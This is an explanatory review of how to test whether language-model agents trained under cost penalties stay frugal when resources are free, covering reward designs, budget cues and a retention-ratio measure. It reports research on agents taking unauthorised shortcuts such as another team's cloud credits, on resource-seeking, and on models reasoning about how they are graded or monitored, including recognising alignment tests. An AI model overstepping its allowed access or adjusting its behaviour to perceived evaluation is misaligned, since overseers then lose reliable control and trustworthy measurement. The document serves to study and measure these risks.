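# Testing whether agents trained under cost penalties stay frugal when nothing is charged

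## Background: one behaviour in training, several possible explanations

A language-model agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a search engine or a program that runs code, that works on a task over many steps. Developers often train such agents with a penalty on the resources they use, so an agent that reaches the same answer with fewer searches gets a higher score. Agents trained this way use fewer resources during training, but it is much less clear what they have learned. They may have become frugal in general, or they may economise only when something in their surroundings indicates a penalty. Either would produce the same behaviour throughout training.

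### Agents, rewards and penalties

The agent works in a loop, which *ComplexMCP* (2026), a test suite for tool-using agents, describes as observe, reason and act. The model receives an observation, such as a user's request, and writes some text. If part of that text has the right format, it triggers a tool, whose output becomes the next observation. The loop ends when the agent answers. Every output stays in the text that the model processes at each later step, so one wasted search makes all the remaining steps more expensive, as Ye, Yao and colleagues (2026) point out in *CARE-PO*.

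In reinforcement learning, the agent attempts a task, usually several times. A program scores each attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make the sequences of actions that scored better more probable. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions, given everything it has observed so far. The survey *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) uses the term "agentic reinforcement learning" only for training that treats the model as a policy that makes a series of decisions, rather than as a generator of single replies.

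In many of these set-ups, the score depends only on whether the final answer is right. Each search costs the developer money but doesn't lower the agent's score, so the agent benefits from making any search with even a slight chance of helping. *LightSearcher* (2025) attributes search agents' excessive tool use to this focus on accuracy. Ye and colleagues had a judge model label 221 attempts by two sizes of the Qwen3.5 model on GAIA, a set of long research-style questions. The judge marked 68% of all tool calls as removable without breaking the chain of evidence behind the answer.

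A cost penalty puts the missing price into the score. In its simplest form:

reward = task success − price × resources used

Task success is scored 1 or 0, and the price converts resource use into units of solved tasks, so at 0.02 per search, fifty searches cancel out one solved task. *Ask Your Advisor* (Sowietzki, Holter and colleagues, 2026) uses almost the same formula to charge for consulting a stronger model, but training updates only a small table covering 24 situations and leaves both language models unchanged. *RetroAgent* (2026), which plans how to synthesise molecules, applies this kind of charge to a language model trained end to end.

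A cost penalty can greatly reduce tool use. Ye and colleagues, whose reward is a more elaborate version of the formula, cut a 9-billion-parameter model's average tool calls on GAIA from 8.26 to 3.42 per question, with almost no change in its success rate (40.2% before, 39.8% after). Reinforcement learning does not inherently favour fewer calls. *LexiHorizon* (2026) encourages more searching, since finding a document may take several wordings of a query, by adding a small bonus per tool call, up to thirty calls, on attempts whose answers earn credit.

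### Why safety researchers care

Cost penalties are usually meant to save money, but another reason to use them is to discourage agents from seeking resources. In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) expect a trained policy to learn the goals most consistently correlated with reward. Many real tasks require the agent to acquire resources first, so training on long tasks scored only by outcome might reinforce acquiring resources as a goal in its own right. According to an older argument, the instrumental convergence thesis, agents with very different final goals may all gather resources because resources help with almost any goal.

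A toy case shows how such a habit can persist after it stops being useful. Langosco and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, rewarded an agent for opening chests in a maze where chests outnumbered keys two to one, then moved it to mazes with twice as many keys as chests. The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless.

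Researchers disagree about how far this applies to language models. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) argues that the leading defences of the instrumental convergence thesis do not establish a version strong enough to support fears of catastrophe. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) argues that the thesis is partly true, and likely to predict behaviour better where agents have a chance at near-absolute power. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) put the same 76 prompts to successive versions of one 7-billion-parameter model. The share of answers with this kind of reasoning was 25.0% after fine-tuning on example answers and 38.2% after further training on preferences between answers. It then peaked at 46.1% early in reinforcement learning and fell to 11.8% by the end. This is evidence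 against the idea that reinforcement learning always pushes models towards such reasoning, but it is less informative about long tasks where gathering resources helps, because the test scored written answers. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested agents on simulated office computing tasks that offered a useful shortcut, such as taking another team's cloud credits. Ten models took the shortcuts in 5.1% of 1,680 runs, most readily when the official route was blocked.

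Penalties are one proposed countermeasure. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, gave an AI the utility function U = u − μR, where u is its task, R measures its impact on the world and μ sets the weight on that impact. A later version, attainable utility preservation, penalises actions that change how well the agent could pursue a range of other goals. The review *Low impact agency* (2023) lists the agent's incentive not to amass power as an added benefit. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) criticises the method for offering no principled way to set the weight on the penalty.

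A penalty per search is far cruder than either, because it counts tool calls and doesn't measure power. Still, anyone who hopes it will teach restraint needs that restraint to persist when tool calls are neither counted nor penalised, since that is when an agent could gather resources unnoticed.

### A running example

Suppose a company builds a research agent that answers questions from a large archive, and the only resource it can use is document searches. (The example and its numbers are invented.) The company trains two copies of the same model on the same questions with the same prompts. The control agent receives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The penalty-trained agent receives the same reward minus 0.02 per search. After training, the control agent averages 20 searches per question and gets 85% right. The penalty-trained agent averages 8 searches and gets 80%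 right.

Each agent has learned behaviour that makes sense for its own reward. With the charge, 8 searches give an average reward of 0.80 − 0.16 = 0.64, while 20 would give only 0.85 − 0.40 = 0.45. Without the charge, 20 searches give a higher average reward than 8 (0.85 compared with 0.80).

One more detail matters. Every training prompt, for both agents, contains a budget line stating how many searches the agent may make, and the allowance is generous enough that neither agent runs into it. Now compare two policies that the penalty-trained agent might have learned:

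- The constant policy makes about 8 searches on every question.
- The conditional policy makes about 8 searches when the prompt contains a budget line, and about 20 when it does not.

The two policies act identically on any prompt with a budget line. If every training prompt has the line, they give the same answers after the same searches and earn the same average reward throughout training. Raising the penalty, training for longer, or testing the agent on new questions that also have the line would not distinguish them, because they differ only on prompts without the line, which never appeared in training.

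This is an instance of a general problem. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) describes an agent trained on labels that are always correct. The agent may learn to predict the correct label or the label the human engineer would give, and both are optimal until the engineer makes a mistake. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) formalise this in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. They call a training situation "non-distinguishing" if every policy that is best for some unintended goal is also best for the intended one. Such situations never provide a signal against the unintended goal. The researchers also prove that a few distinguishing situations may not be enough, because training only finds approximately the best policy.

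In the running example, suppose the budget line is missing from one training question in a hundred, though the charge still applies. The conditional policy makes 20 searches on that question and loses 0.64 − 0.45 = 0.19. Averaged over all hundred questions, the loss is 0.0019, which a noisy training run could easily fail to correct.

If the policies earn the same reward in training, something other than reward must determine which one the model learns. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, name two candidates, which are chance and the model's inductive biases (the kinds of solution it tends to learn). Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, analyse an idealised model in which training only adjusts the weights on a fixed set of policies. If two policies with weights w₁ and w₂ share the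 highest reward r, and the average reward over the whole mixture is r̄, then the logarithm of w₁/w₂ grows at the rate (w₁ − w₂)(r − r̄). So as long as worse policies keep the average below r, the ratio keeps shifting towards whichever of the two began with more weight. In the running example, the conditional policy would have a head start if the base model already tended to heed stated budgets.

The same researchers built a small language model with two such policies inside it. One answered multiple-choice questions labelled "A" and refused those labelled "B", and the other did the reverse. Reinforcement learning on the "A" questions alone raised accuracy on them from 40% to 63% and cut accuracy on the "B" questions from 40% to zero, though the questions under the two labels were identical. The experiment shows that reward on one set of prompts can select a policy regardless of what that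 policy does on others. It doesn't show how often ordinary training produces anything similar, because the researchers planted both policies by fine-tuning.

Real training runs can resemble the invented one. In *One Policy, Any Budget*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) trained search agents with a reward that includes a bonus for correct answers, based on the share of the search budget left unused. Early in training, the agent receives a running count of searches used and remaining. Later, it receives only the total at the start. The tests also state a budget in the prompt, so they show that the agents use stated budgets well but not what they would do with no stated budget and no reward for using fewer searches.

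### Two ends of a range, and two rivals

An environment is charged if using resources lowers the agent's reward or draws down an allowance, and free if using them does neither and harms nobody. A cue is any feature the agent can observe that predicted a charge in training. Cues can include a tool's name, a task's format, or a budget mention, which is text giving the agent its total or remaining allowance.

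*Stable frugality* is restraint that persists when resource use is free and nothing signals a charge. *Cue-conditioned economy* is restraint that appears only when the agent observes features that accompanied charges in training. The constant policy is a pure case of the first, and the conditional policy is a pure case of the second. A real agent may well fall between them, making, say, 13 searches when the budget line disappears. Shah and colleagues found something like this in a small game where agents collect apples and can pick up shields against monsters. Training episodes were so short that monsters were nearly always present, so the agent could have learned to prefer shields always or only when monsters were around. In longer episodes, once the monsters were gone, it still collected more shields than it should have, but fewer than it would have with a fixed preference for shields.

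Ye and colleagues trained their agent with a tag in the prompt asking for low or high effort, but left the tag out of a fifth of the training attempts. They penalised tool calls in those attempts too, so a missing tag never meant that calls would go unpenalised. At 9 billion parameters, the agent averaged 3.42 tool calls with the low tag, 4.44 with the high tag and 4.29 with no tag. The untagged average was about half the untrained model's 8.26, but it doesn't show that the agent stays frugal when calls are not penalised.

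Two further explanations fit the 8 searches equally well. The agent may be unable to use more, perhaps because penalised training has weakened its ability to reword a failed query, so that a ninth search only repeats the eighth. Or it may know of no use for more, because nothing it has observed indicates that further searching would improve the answer. Further searching may in fact not help, given how many calls Ye and colleagues found to be removable. Without the charge and the budget line, an agent with cue-conditioned economy goes back to about 20 searches, while an agent with stable frugality stays at 8, as does one that cannot use more or knows of no use for more.

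*ProMMSearchAgent* (2026) describes a reward that shrank by a tenth whenever the agent used a tool. This seemed to produce a "tool-shy" policy, one that searched too little even on questions that called for it. The agent may have been reluctant to search, but it may also have lost the skill or failed to recognise which questions needed a search. Usefulness alone can also change behaviour, so an agent that leaves an option alone is not necessarily showing restraint. When Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues gave agents permission to take a shortcut, the share of runs in which they took it was 7.6 percentage points lower if the shortcut did not help with the task.

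Spending more when resources are free is not a fault in itself either. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026) treats the right amount of exploration as depending on its cost and on the agent's uncertainty. By that standard, the research agent ought to search more once the price drops to zero, since the extra searches raise its accuracy from 80% to 85%. The problem with cue-conditioned economy is that the agent responds to signs of a charge rather than to the charge itself, so it will overspend where a real cost is unannounced and underspend where a leftover budget line no longer applies. A company that only wants a smaller bill and always displays the budget may be happy with that, but one that relies on the penalty to limit resource gathering in places it has not thought to meter would need stable frugality.

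## What penalised training rewards, and which cues it supplies

The running example uses the simplest penalty, a fixed amount per search. Developers use several others, and not all of them reward frugality. Some penalise every search, while others penalise only going over a limit, so the agent can search freely up to that limit. Penalties also differ in how much of the charge the agent can see.

Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026), in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, trained the same models under ten different penalties. They express spending as a share of the allowance:

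c = resources used / allowance

An agent with c = 1 has used exactly its allowance. R is 1 if the agent completes the task and 0 otherwise.

### Four ways to charge

Four of the ten cover the main designs:

- Linear charge: the reward is R − min(1, c/2), so the agent pays from its first action.
- Zero for overspending: the reward is R if c ≤ 1, and 0 otherwise.
- Negative for overspending: the reward is R if c ≤ 1, and −1 otherwise.
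- Cutoff: the environment ends the episode before any action that would exceed the allowance, and the reward is R at that point.

If the research agent has an allowance of 10 searches, the rewards are as follows.

| Outcome | Linear charge | Zero for overspending | Negative for overspending | Cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right after 4 searches | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Right after 10 searches | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
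| Right after 12 searches | 0.4 | 0 | −1 | 0 (stopped at 10) |
| Wrong after 4 searches | −0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong after 12 searches | −0.6 | 0 | −1 | 0 (stopped at 10) |

Only the linear charge rewards using fewer searches than the allowance. With an allowance of 10, it deducts 1/(2 × 10) = 0.05 per search, so a search is worth making only if it raises the chance of a right answer by more than 5 percentage points. With an allowance of 25, the deduction falls to 0.02, as in the running example. The agent can therefore work out the charge per search from the stated allowance. The total charge stops growing at twice the allowance.

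A linear charge can also reward an agent for giving up. Suppose 10 searches incur a total charge of 0.5 and give the agent a 40% chance of answering a hard question. The expected reward is 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1, so the agent does better to guess without searching, even if the guess is always wrong. Giving up like this would look like frugality in a count of searches. Lee, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When Thinking Is Not Enough*, avoid the problem by charging only for correct answers. Their reward is R × (1 − λĈ), where Ĉ is the cost of the attempt, scaled for the problem, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. *FrogNano* (2026), which describes a coding agent, charges only successful runs that exceed a free allowance of N tokens. Such a run earns 1 − α ln(n/N), where n is the number of tokens it uses. If α were 0.2, a run twice as long as the free allowance would earn 0.86. Neither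 rule charges for failed attempts, so the agent has little reason to be frugal on questions it expects to get wrong.

Giving the agent zero reward when it exceeds a limit teaches it to stay under that limit, which is different from saving. With a limit of 25 searches, the research agent could keep making 20 per question, as the control agent does. Unless the limit is tight, training may produce no saving for a later test to detect.

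Agents sometimes save more than the reward requires. In *DLER*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025) gave reasoning models zero reward for any response longer than a fixed limit. In one training run with a limit of 4,000 tokens, response length settled at about 2,000, although the reward did not favour 2,000 over 4,000. The researchers attribute this to easy prompts, which the model could answer correctly and briefly on every attempt. When they dropped prompts on which all attempts earned the same reward, the model learned to use more of the limit. An experimenter therefore has to measure how much an agent saves in the charged environment and can't infer it from the reward formula.

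A negative reward makes overspending worse than failing. If the agent has made 10 searches and expects two more to settle the question, it scores higher by stopping with a wrong answer (0) than by continuing to a right one (−1). Lamb and colleagues found that this penalty generally kept agents within the allowance most often. However, its rate of success within the allowance averaged 6.0 percentage points below the best penalty's, compared with 3.3 points below for the zero reward. They suggest that the agent becomes hesitant near the limit. *Agentic Chain-of-Thought Steering for Efficient and Controllable LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes the same incentive to stop early on unsolved questions, and its reward also penalises wrong answers that leave much of the budget unused. Strong penalties early in training may also stop an agent from exploring its tools at all, according to *Learning When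 Not to Act* (2026).

A cutoff forces the agent to stay within its allowance in every training episode. As Lamb and colleagues point out, this compliance is no evidence that the agent has learned to stop by itself. It has never acted beyond the limit, so training has neither rewarded nor discouraged anything it might do there. Letting the agent overspend and then giving it zero reward is more informative. If another attempt at the same task succeeds within the allowance, the algorithm makes the overspending attempt's actions less probable, including those past the limit. The average shortfall was 7.6 points with the cutoff and 3.3 points with the zero reward. To find out whether an agent trained with a cutoff would stop voluntarily, the experimenter has to remove the cutoff during testing.

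The other six penalties are smoother versions of these or adjust the size of the deduction during training. The one with the smallest average shortfall (2.9 points) combines two deductions. The first grows with the size of the overspend, up to 0.5. The second is a flat deduction for any overspend, also at most 0.5, which the algorithm raises whenever the agent overspends in more than 5% of attempts at a given allowance. A right answer after 12 searches could therefore earn as little as 1 − 0.1 − 0.5 = 0.4. Each allowance has its own flat deduction, so the same proportional overspend can lose the agent more reward under one stated allowance than under another.

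### What the agent can see of the charge

The agent can respond to a charge only through cues, and the most obvious cue is text that announces it.

*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a commercial model trained this way. A line at the start of the system prompt gives a reasoning effort b between 1 and 100. The model pays a linear charge per reasoning token, up to a maximum, and the price depends on b:

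k(b) = k₀ exp(−(b − b_min)/τ)

Here k₀ is the penalty rate at b_min, the lowest effort level used in training, and τ controls how fast the rate falls as effort rises. Raising the effort by τ cuts the rate by about 63%. Since the effort number in the prompt sets the rate, a model that was equally brief at every effort level would get less reward than one that adjusted its brevity to the number. This training therefore selects for conditional behaviour, which the developer wants because customers choose between "low", "high" and "max" settings (efforts of 50, 75 and 100).

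A visible number influences a model much less if the number doesn't predict the penalty. *e1* (2025) reports training a model with an effort number in its prompt under two rewards. Changing the number changed how many tokens the model used when the reward depended on the number, but made no difference when the reward contained a small length penalty that was the same at every effort level.

In the running example, the research agent's budget line is always present and the penalty per search never changes. Reading the line therefore doesn't increase the agent's reward, and the agent may well ignore it. If the company instead varied the allowance and tied the penalty per search to it, as the linear charge above does, the reward would favour an agent that reads the line.

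Other penalties are applied without telling the model. The *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a method that sets a token budget for each problem from the lengths of the model's own correct answers, and gives zero reward to responses that exceed it. Training alternates between phases with and without this limit. The phases differ only in how the reward is calculated, so the model cannot tell them apart. However, it could learn to respond to difficulty, because the limit applies only to problems that the model already solves at more than a set rate. Problems that look easy are therefore more likely to have the limit applied.

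The method cut an earlier Kimi model's output by 25 to 30% on average, with a negligible effect on performance. After training on mathematics and programming alone, the model also wrote less on GPQA (graduate-level science) and MMLU-Pro (a broad range of academic subjects). This is weak evidence of a general habit, because those sets also consist of self-contained questions with checkable answers, and the format of the task is one of the few cues left when no text mentions a charge. According to the same report, models trained under rigid budgets often fail to use extra tokens later, even on complex problems. This could equally be lasting restraint or a lost ability to reason at length.

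An experimenter can test the effect of a visible allowance by deleting the text that states it. When a penalty is unannounced, there is no such text, so the experimenter has to vary the tasks, tools or format instead.

### Ten penalties and a control that only read the budget

Lamb and colleagues come closest to comparing a penalty-trained agent with a proper control. They trained Qwen3.5 models with 4 billion and 9 billion parameters in two environments. In AppWorld, the agent carries out everyday tasks by writing Python code that calls simulated apps, such as a payment service. In BabyAI, the agent navigates a grid of rooms and objects from text descriptions. The AppWorld agents had budgets on steps (one block of code each), tokens, or API calls (individual requests to an app). The BabyAI agents had budgets on turns.

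The researchers trained a separate agent for each combination of environment, resource and penalty, with six allowances per agent. The prompt included the total allowance, and the environment showed how much was left after every step. They set the AppWorld allowances at values from the 1st to the 90th percentile of the control agent's usage, which gave the larger model between 10 and 29 steps. Each AppWorld test used 168 new tasks, with four attempts per task at each allowance. Runs continued even if the agent exceeded its allowance.

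The control agent received the same prompts, including the budget text, but its reward depended only on completing the task. It spent more on harder tasks but about the same whatever allowance the prompt stated, so reading about a budget during training had not by itself taught it to adjust its spending to the allowance. The penalty-trained agents generally used more steps and tokens when the stated allowance was larger, most clearly on hard tasks. Their spending therefore depended on the number in the prompt, but they might still have some restraint that would remain without the budget text.

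By contrast, the number of API calls rose sharply with task difficulty but changed comparatively little with the allowance, even in agents trained with API-call budgets.

Perhaps the task mostly determines how many calls the agent needs. To send a payment, for example, it may have to log in, find the recipient and make the transfer, however large its allowance. *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?* (2026) reports a similar pattern on τ²-bench, a set of customer-service tasks, where raising a model's reasoning effort increased its tokens but hardly changed its number of turns. On the software tasks of SWE-bench Verified, the number of turns rose too, so some tasks determine the number of actions more than others.

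The flat pattern could also appear if agents had learned to avoid unnecessary calls whatever their allowance. The prompt for agents with API-call budgets included advice not to repeat lookups or make calls just in case, and this advice was the same at every allowance. An agent that followed it and ignored its allowance would produce the same pattern as one whose tasks left it no choice about how many calls to make.

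A less likely explanation is that the API-call budgets were too similar to matter. In training, the larger model's call budgets ran from 10 to 29, the same range as its step budgets, and its use of steps did respond. Agents can easily save steps by putting several calls into one block of code, but they have no comparable way to save calls. This favours the idea that the task fixes most of the calls. Comparing the penalty-trained agent with the control agent on the same tasks would help to settle this. If both make about as many calls, the task probably sets the number. If the penalty-trained agent makes fewer at every budget, it has learned to save calls regardless of the stated budget. Even that would not establish stable frugality, because every prompt still contained a budget.

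### Saving one resource by spending another

API calls don't count towards a step budget, and the prompt advised agents to put several into one step. Lamb and colleagues found that, for the 9-billion-parameter model, agents trained with three of the penalties averaged about 1.9 calls per step with a budget of 10 steps, and 1.5 to 1.6 with a budget of 32. The control agent, which was given the same advice, stayed at around one.

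A task that needs 19 calls takes 19 steps at one call per step, but only 10 steps at 1.9 calls per step. The agent nearly halves the number of penalised steps while making the same number of calls, so a falling step count doesn't show that it is doing less.

These figures cover only episodes that finished within the budget. With 10 steps, an agent that doesn't batch its calls may rarely finish, which would push the average up. The control agent's average stayed near one under the same selection, so selection alone probably doesn't explain the gap. With a budget of 15 steps, the untrained model averaged 1.45 calls per step, the control agent 1.03 and the penalty-trained agents 1.63 to 1.76. Training on task success alone seems to have reduced batching, so comparing the penalty-trained agents only with the control agent overstates how far the penalty moved them from the untrained model.

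The same shift can happen wherever developers penalise the use of one resource and leave a substitute unpenalised. The search agents trained by Sun and colleagues can keep reasoning after they run out of searches. *Thinking-Based Non-Thinking* (2026) studies models that choose whether to reason before they answer. The training program classifies a response as "non-thinking" by how it begins, so a model can skip the reasoning section and then reason at length in its answer. The method gives a reward of −2 to non-thinking responses above a length limit. In the running example, the research agent could cut its searches from 20 to 8 by requesting 50 documents per search instead of 10. It would then read up to 400 documents instead of 200.

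Developers can limit this by penalising both resources. *Traverse* (2026), which describes a web-search agent, ranks correct attempts by their number of search rounds plus λ times their number of calls. With λ at 0.1, twenty calls total 22 if made one at a time and 12 if made in ten pairs. Batching still lowers the total, but every extra call raises it. Substitution can also reduce the overall cost when every resource has a price. Lee and colleagues let a small model consult three outside models at different prices and counted the cost of running the small model as well. After reinforcement learning, it made repeated cheap queries and matched the performance of the strongest outside model at nearly the cost of the cheapest.

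If a penalty is meant to curb resource gathering, the uncharged resources matter at least as much as the charged one. Counting only steps could make an agent look frugal when it has merely learned to do more in each step.

### Transfer with the budget still in view

Lamb and colleagues also tested their agents on unfamiliar tasks without retraining them. One test used 417 AppWorld tasks, including harder ones and ones involving apps the agents had not seen. Another used 3,116 scenarios from ASTRA, a personal-assistant benchmark covering email, calendars and messages, with budgets of 2 to 14 steps. In both tests, agents trained with the better penalties generally succeeded within the budget more often, and overspent less often, than the control agent and the untrained model.

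The agents' budgeting therefore doesn't depend on the particular apps or tasks in their training. But the ASTRA prompts stated a step budget in the same words as the training prompts, and the researchers had adapted ASTRA so that agents used it through the same kind of Python code as in training. So this test can't distinguish agents that are frugal only when these cues are present from agents that are frugal without them.

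The budget text contained the total allowance, a running count of what remained, advice on saving the resource, and an instruction to stay within the limit. Lamb and colleagues state that they did not test these components separately, so their results apply to the whole combination of prompt and training. The batching, for instance, might depend on the total allowance, the running count or the explicit advice to batch. Most comparisons also rest on a single training run. When the researchers repeated the training for one penalty with two more random seeds, success rates at intermediate budgets differed by around ten percentage points. The difference between penalised and unpenalised agents is better supported than the ranking of the penalties, since it recurs across model sizes, resources and environments.

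## Measuring spending where nothing is charged

Lamb and colleagues stated a budget in every test, so their agents always had a visible reason to economise. To test whether a penalty-trained agent economises without such a reason, an experimenter needs a free environment so similar to the charged one that the missing charge is the only likely explanation for a difference in spending.

### Building a free environment

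The simplest approach is to copy the charged environment and change only the parts that involve the charge. In the running example, the company sets aside 200 questions that neither agent saw in training and gives each one to both agents in both the charged and free versions. The weights stay fixed during testing and every run starts from an empty context, so nothing carries over between runs. Reusing the questions also keeps the difficulty equal. If the free version needs different questions, the company can check that they are equally difficult using the control agent, which should make about 20 searches in both versions.

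The search tool has to stay the same too. *BrowseComp-Plus* (2025), which introduces a set of hard research questions, reports that agents with a better retriever (the program that picks documents for a query) answer more questions correctly and make fewer searches. Upgrading the retriever between the two tests could therefore look like a change in frugality. Live web search always has this problem, and *CAFE* (2026) cites it as a reason to prefer a fixed collection with a local retriever. The BrowseComp-Plus collection would be a reasonable base for a free environment. According to *CORE* (2026), it has 830 questions and 100,195 documents, including many that look relevant but don't help.

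Next, the experimenter sets the charge to zero in the score and removes the allowance, the cutoff and anything else that could indicate a charge to the agent, such as a running count or a warning about heavy use. A language model can process only a limited amount of text at once, and every search result takes up some of that space, so uncharged searches may still draw down an allowance that is easy to miss. The company should leave room for far more than 20 searches and check that no time limit or rate limit ends a run early.

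The test questions must also be ones on which extra searches improve the answer. If 8 searches are enough, even an agent with no frugality may stop at 8. To find suitable questions, the company can stop the control agent after 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20 searches, make it answer each time, and keep the kinds of question on which accuracy is still rising after the eighth search. It should select the questions using separate runs from the ones it later measures. Otherwise it would tend to pick questions on which the control agent happened to search a lot, which would inflate the control's average.

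Harder questions usually leave more room for useful searching, unless they are too hard for the agent. In *CAFE*'s tests on BrowseComp-Plus, a 7-billion-parameter model gave exactly the right answer to 4.4% of questions before training and 7.7% after the most successful training. A twentieth search would seldom change such a weak agent's answer from wrong to right.

Finally, the spending must not harm anyone. An agent might search less because its searches slow down a server that other people use, or because somebody has to pay for them. An agent with no general tendency to save could do this out of consideration for others. Searching a local copy of the archive on a machine that nobody else needs avoids the problem, provided the agent has no reason to think its searches burden anyone.

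### What removing a charge can change

The score used to adjust a model's weights in training normally never appears in the text the model reads, so an agent with fixed weights can't sense it. *Reward is not the optimization target*, an essay about the policy-gradient methods behind much of this training, warns against assuming that the trained agent will seek reward. Training on a reward doesn't necessarily produce a "reward optimizer", which the essay defines as an agent that reliably prefers getting the reward without completing the task over completing the task without the reward.

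Suppose the company changes the price from 0.02 to 0 in its scoring program and leaves the prompts, tools and messages alone. The agent receives the same inputs as before, so it still makes 8 searches, apart from random variation. Any agent would appear perfectly frugal in this test, including one that follows the conditional policy. Removing a charge can affect a fixed agent only through what the agent sees. In the running example, the company would therefore have to delete the budget line and check whether other cues remain.

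Agents can also assume a charge that isn't there. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (OpenAI, 2026) describes models that reason about how their environment grades or monitors them. This reasoning became more common during part of the reinforcement learning for OpenAI's o3 model, before any safety training, and it was sometimes wrong. For example, a model could recognise an alignment test but conclude that it rewarded obedience when it was meant to reward refusal. Reviewers confirmed such reasoning in about 0.01% of a sample of recent internal conversations with OpenAI's coding agent. In one artificial test, an impossible coding task, the rate was 58.3% for the deployed version of o3. A test environment where nothing is charged is also artificial, so the experimenter should check the agent's reasoning for guesses about hidden costs. Finding none would not rule them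 out, since a model may not write down everything that influences it.

The main measurement should come from an environment that doesn't mention cost at all. Telling the agent that searches are free and unlimited is worth testing as an extra condition, but this brings up cost, and the agent may take it as permission or even encouragement to search more.

### The retention ratio

The retention ratio measures how much of the saving survives when the charge goes:

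retention ratio = (control spending − penalised spending, in the free environment) / (control spending − penalised spending, in the charged environment)

Suppose the control agent makes 20 searches per question in both environments, and the penalty-trained agent makes 8 in the charged one, a saving of 12. If the penalty-trained agent makes 17 searches in the free environment, it saves only 3 there. The ratio is then 3/12 = 0.25, meaning three quarters of the saving disappeared in the free environment. If the agent makes only 9 searches there, the ratio is 11/12 = 0.92. A ratio near zero suggests cue-conditioned economy. A ratio near one fits stable frugality, but it also fits an agent that can't make more searches or has no use for them.

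Subtracting the control agent's spending removes effects unrelated to the penalty. For instance, if a budget line made any model search less, the control agent would also search less when the line was present. But the subtraction works properly only if the two environments are well matched. The table gives the two cases above and three in which the ratio is misleading.

| Case | Control, charged | Penalised, charged | Control, free | Penalised, free | Retention ratio |
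|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most of the saving disappears | 20 | 8 | 20 | 17 | 0.25 |
| Most of the saving remains | 20 | 8 | 20 | 9 | 0.92 |
| Free questions are easier | 20 | 8 | 10 | 8 | 0.17 |
| Free questions are harder | 20 | 8 | 40 | 28 | 1.00 |
| Almost no saving to begin with | 20 | 19 | 20 | 18 | 2.00 |

If the free questions are easier, the penalty-trained agent still makes 8 searches, but the retention ratio is close to zero because the control agent also needs few. If they are harder, the ratio is 1.00 even though the agent's savings relative to the control fall from 60% to 30%. A paper that reports a retention ratio should therefore include the four averages behind it, and preferably the percentage savings.

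The ratio in the last case is mostly noise. Suppose the number of searches varies from question to question with a standard deviation of 6, and each average comes from 200 questions. If the runs are treated as independent, the standard error is about 0.42 for each average and about 0.6 for the difference between two averages. For the agent that goes from 8 searches to 17, the 95% range for the ratio is roughly 0.15 to 0.35, which is narrow enough to be useful. For an agent whose charged saving is only 1 search, the standard error of the denominator is more than half its size, and the ratio could take almost any value. It makes sense to fix a minimum charged saving in advance and to calculate no ratio below it. The 95% range covers only variation between questions. A second training run might produce a different agent, so the experimenter also needs several runs of each kind.

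An average can also hide variation between questions. An agent that makes 14 searches on every free question has a retention ratio of 0.5, and so does one that makes 8 on half the questions and 20 on the other half. The second pattern suggests that some questions still contain a cue.

### Recording each turn

The total number of searches doesn't show when or why the agent stopped. For each turn, the experimenter should record the query, the documents it returned, the tokens the agent read and wrote, and any cost information visible at the time. This record can show whether an agent starts frugally in the free environment and then searches more freely after several searches bring no warning. Such an agent might average 14 searches, but the later ones would be a reaction to what it had seen during the run. The record would also show whether an agent makes fewer searches but requests more documents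 each time.

It also helps to distinguish restraint from skill. The penalty-trained agent that makes 8 searches may have learned to write better queries, in which case it may need no more than 8 in any environment. Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026), in *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?*, dealt with a similar problem in models that reason before they answer. When a model's reasoning is shorter, it may be more efficient, or the model may just have stopped sooner. To tell these apart, they compared two runs on the same question after the same amount of reasoning. For example, if a low-effort run finished after 600 tokens, they cut the high-effort run off at 600 tokens and checked which answer it favoured at that point.

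In tests of two gpt-oss models at different effort settings, completed low- and medium-effort runs were 14.5 to 26.3 percentage points more accurate than high-effort runs cut off at the same length. Most of the advantage at a fixed checkpoint of 512 tokens came from pairs in which the lower-effort run had finished and the high-effort run had not, so it doesn't necessarily show a large gain in efficiency. Pairs in which both runs were still reasoning contributed between −1.0 and +3.2 points. High-effort runs could also be more accurate if the researchers let them finish.

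Carlon and colleagues also told Qwen3-14B to reason concisely and prioritize an early usable answer, which raised its accuracy at 512 tokens by 3.8 points on 500 MMLU-Pro questions. Accuracy still rose by 2.7 points among pairs in which neither run had finished, so the gain didn't come only from stopping sooner. The instruction had also improved the unfinished reasoning. All of these experiments varied prompts and settings, and none involved penalty-trained agents, but the same method could easily be used to test them.

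In the running example, the company would stop the control agent after 8 searches and make it answer. If it gets 80% right, the same as the penalty-trained agent, then the penalty-trained agent has mainly learned to stop sooner, and a high retention ratio would be a sign of restraint. If the control agent gets only 65% right, the penalty-trained agent has learned to search better, and a high retention ratio may largely reflect skill.

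### Why retraining answers a different question

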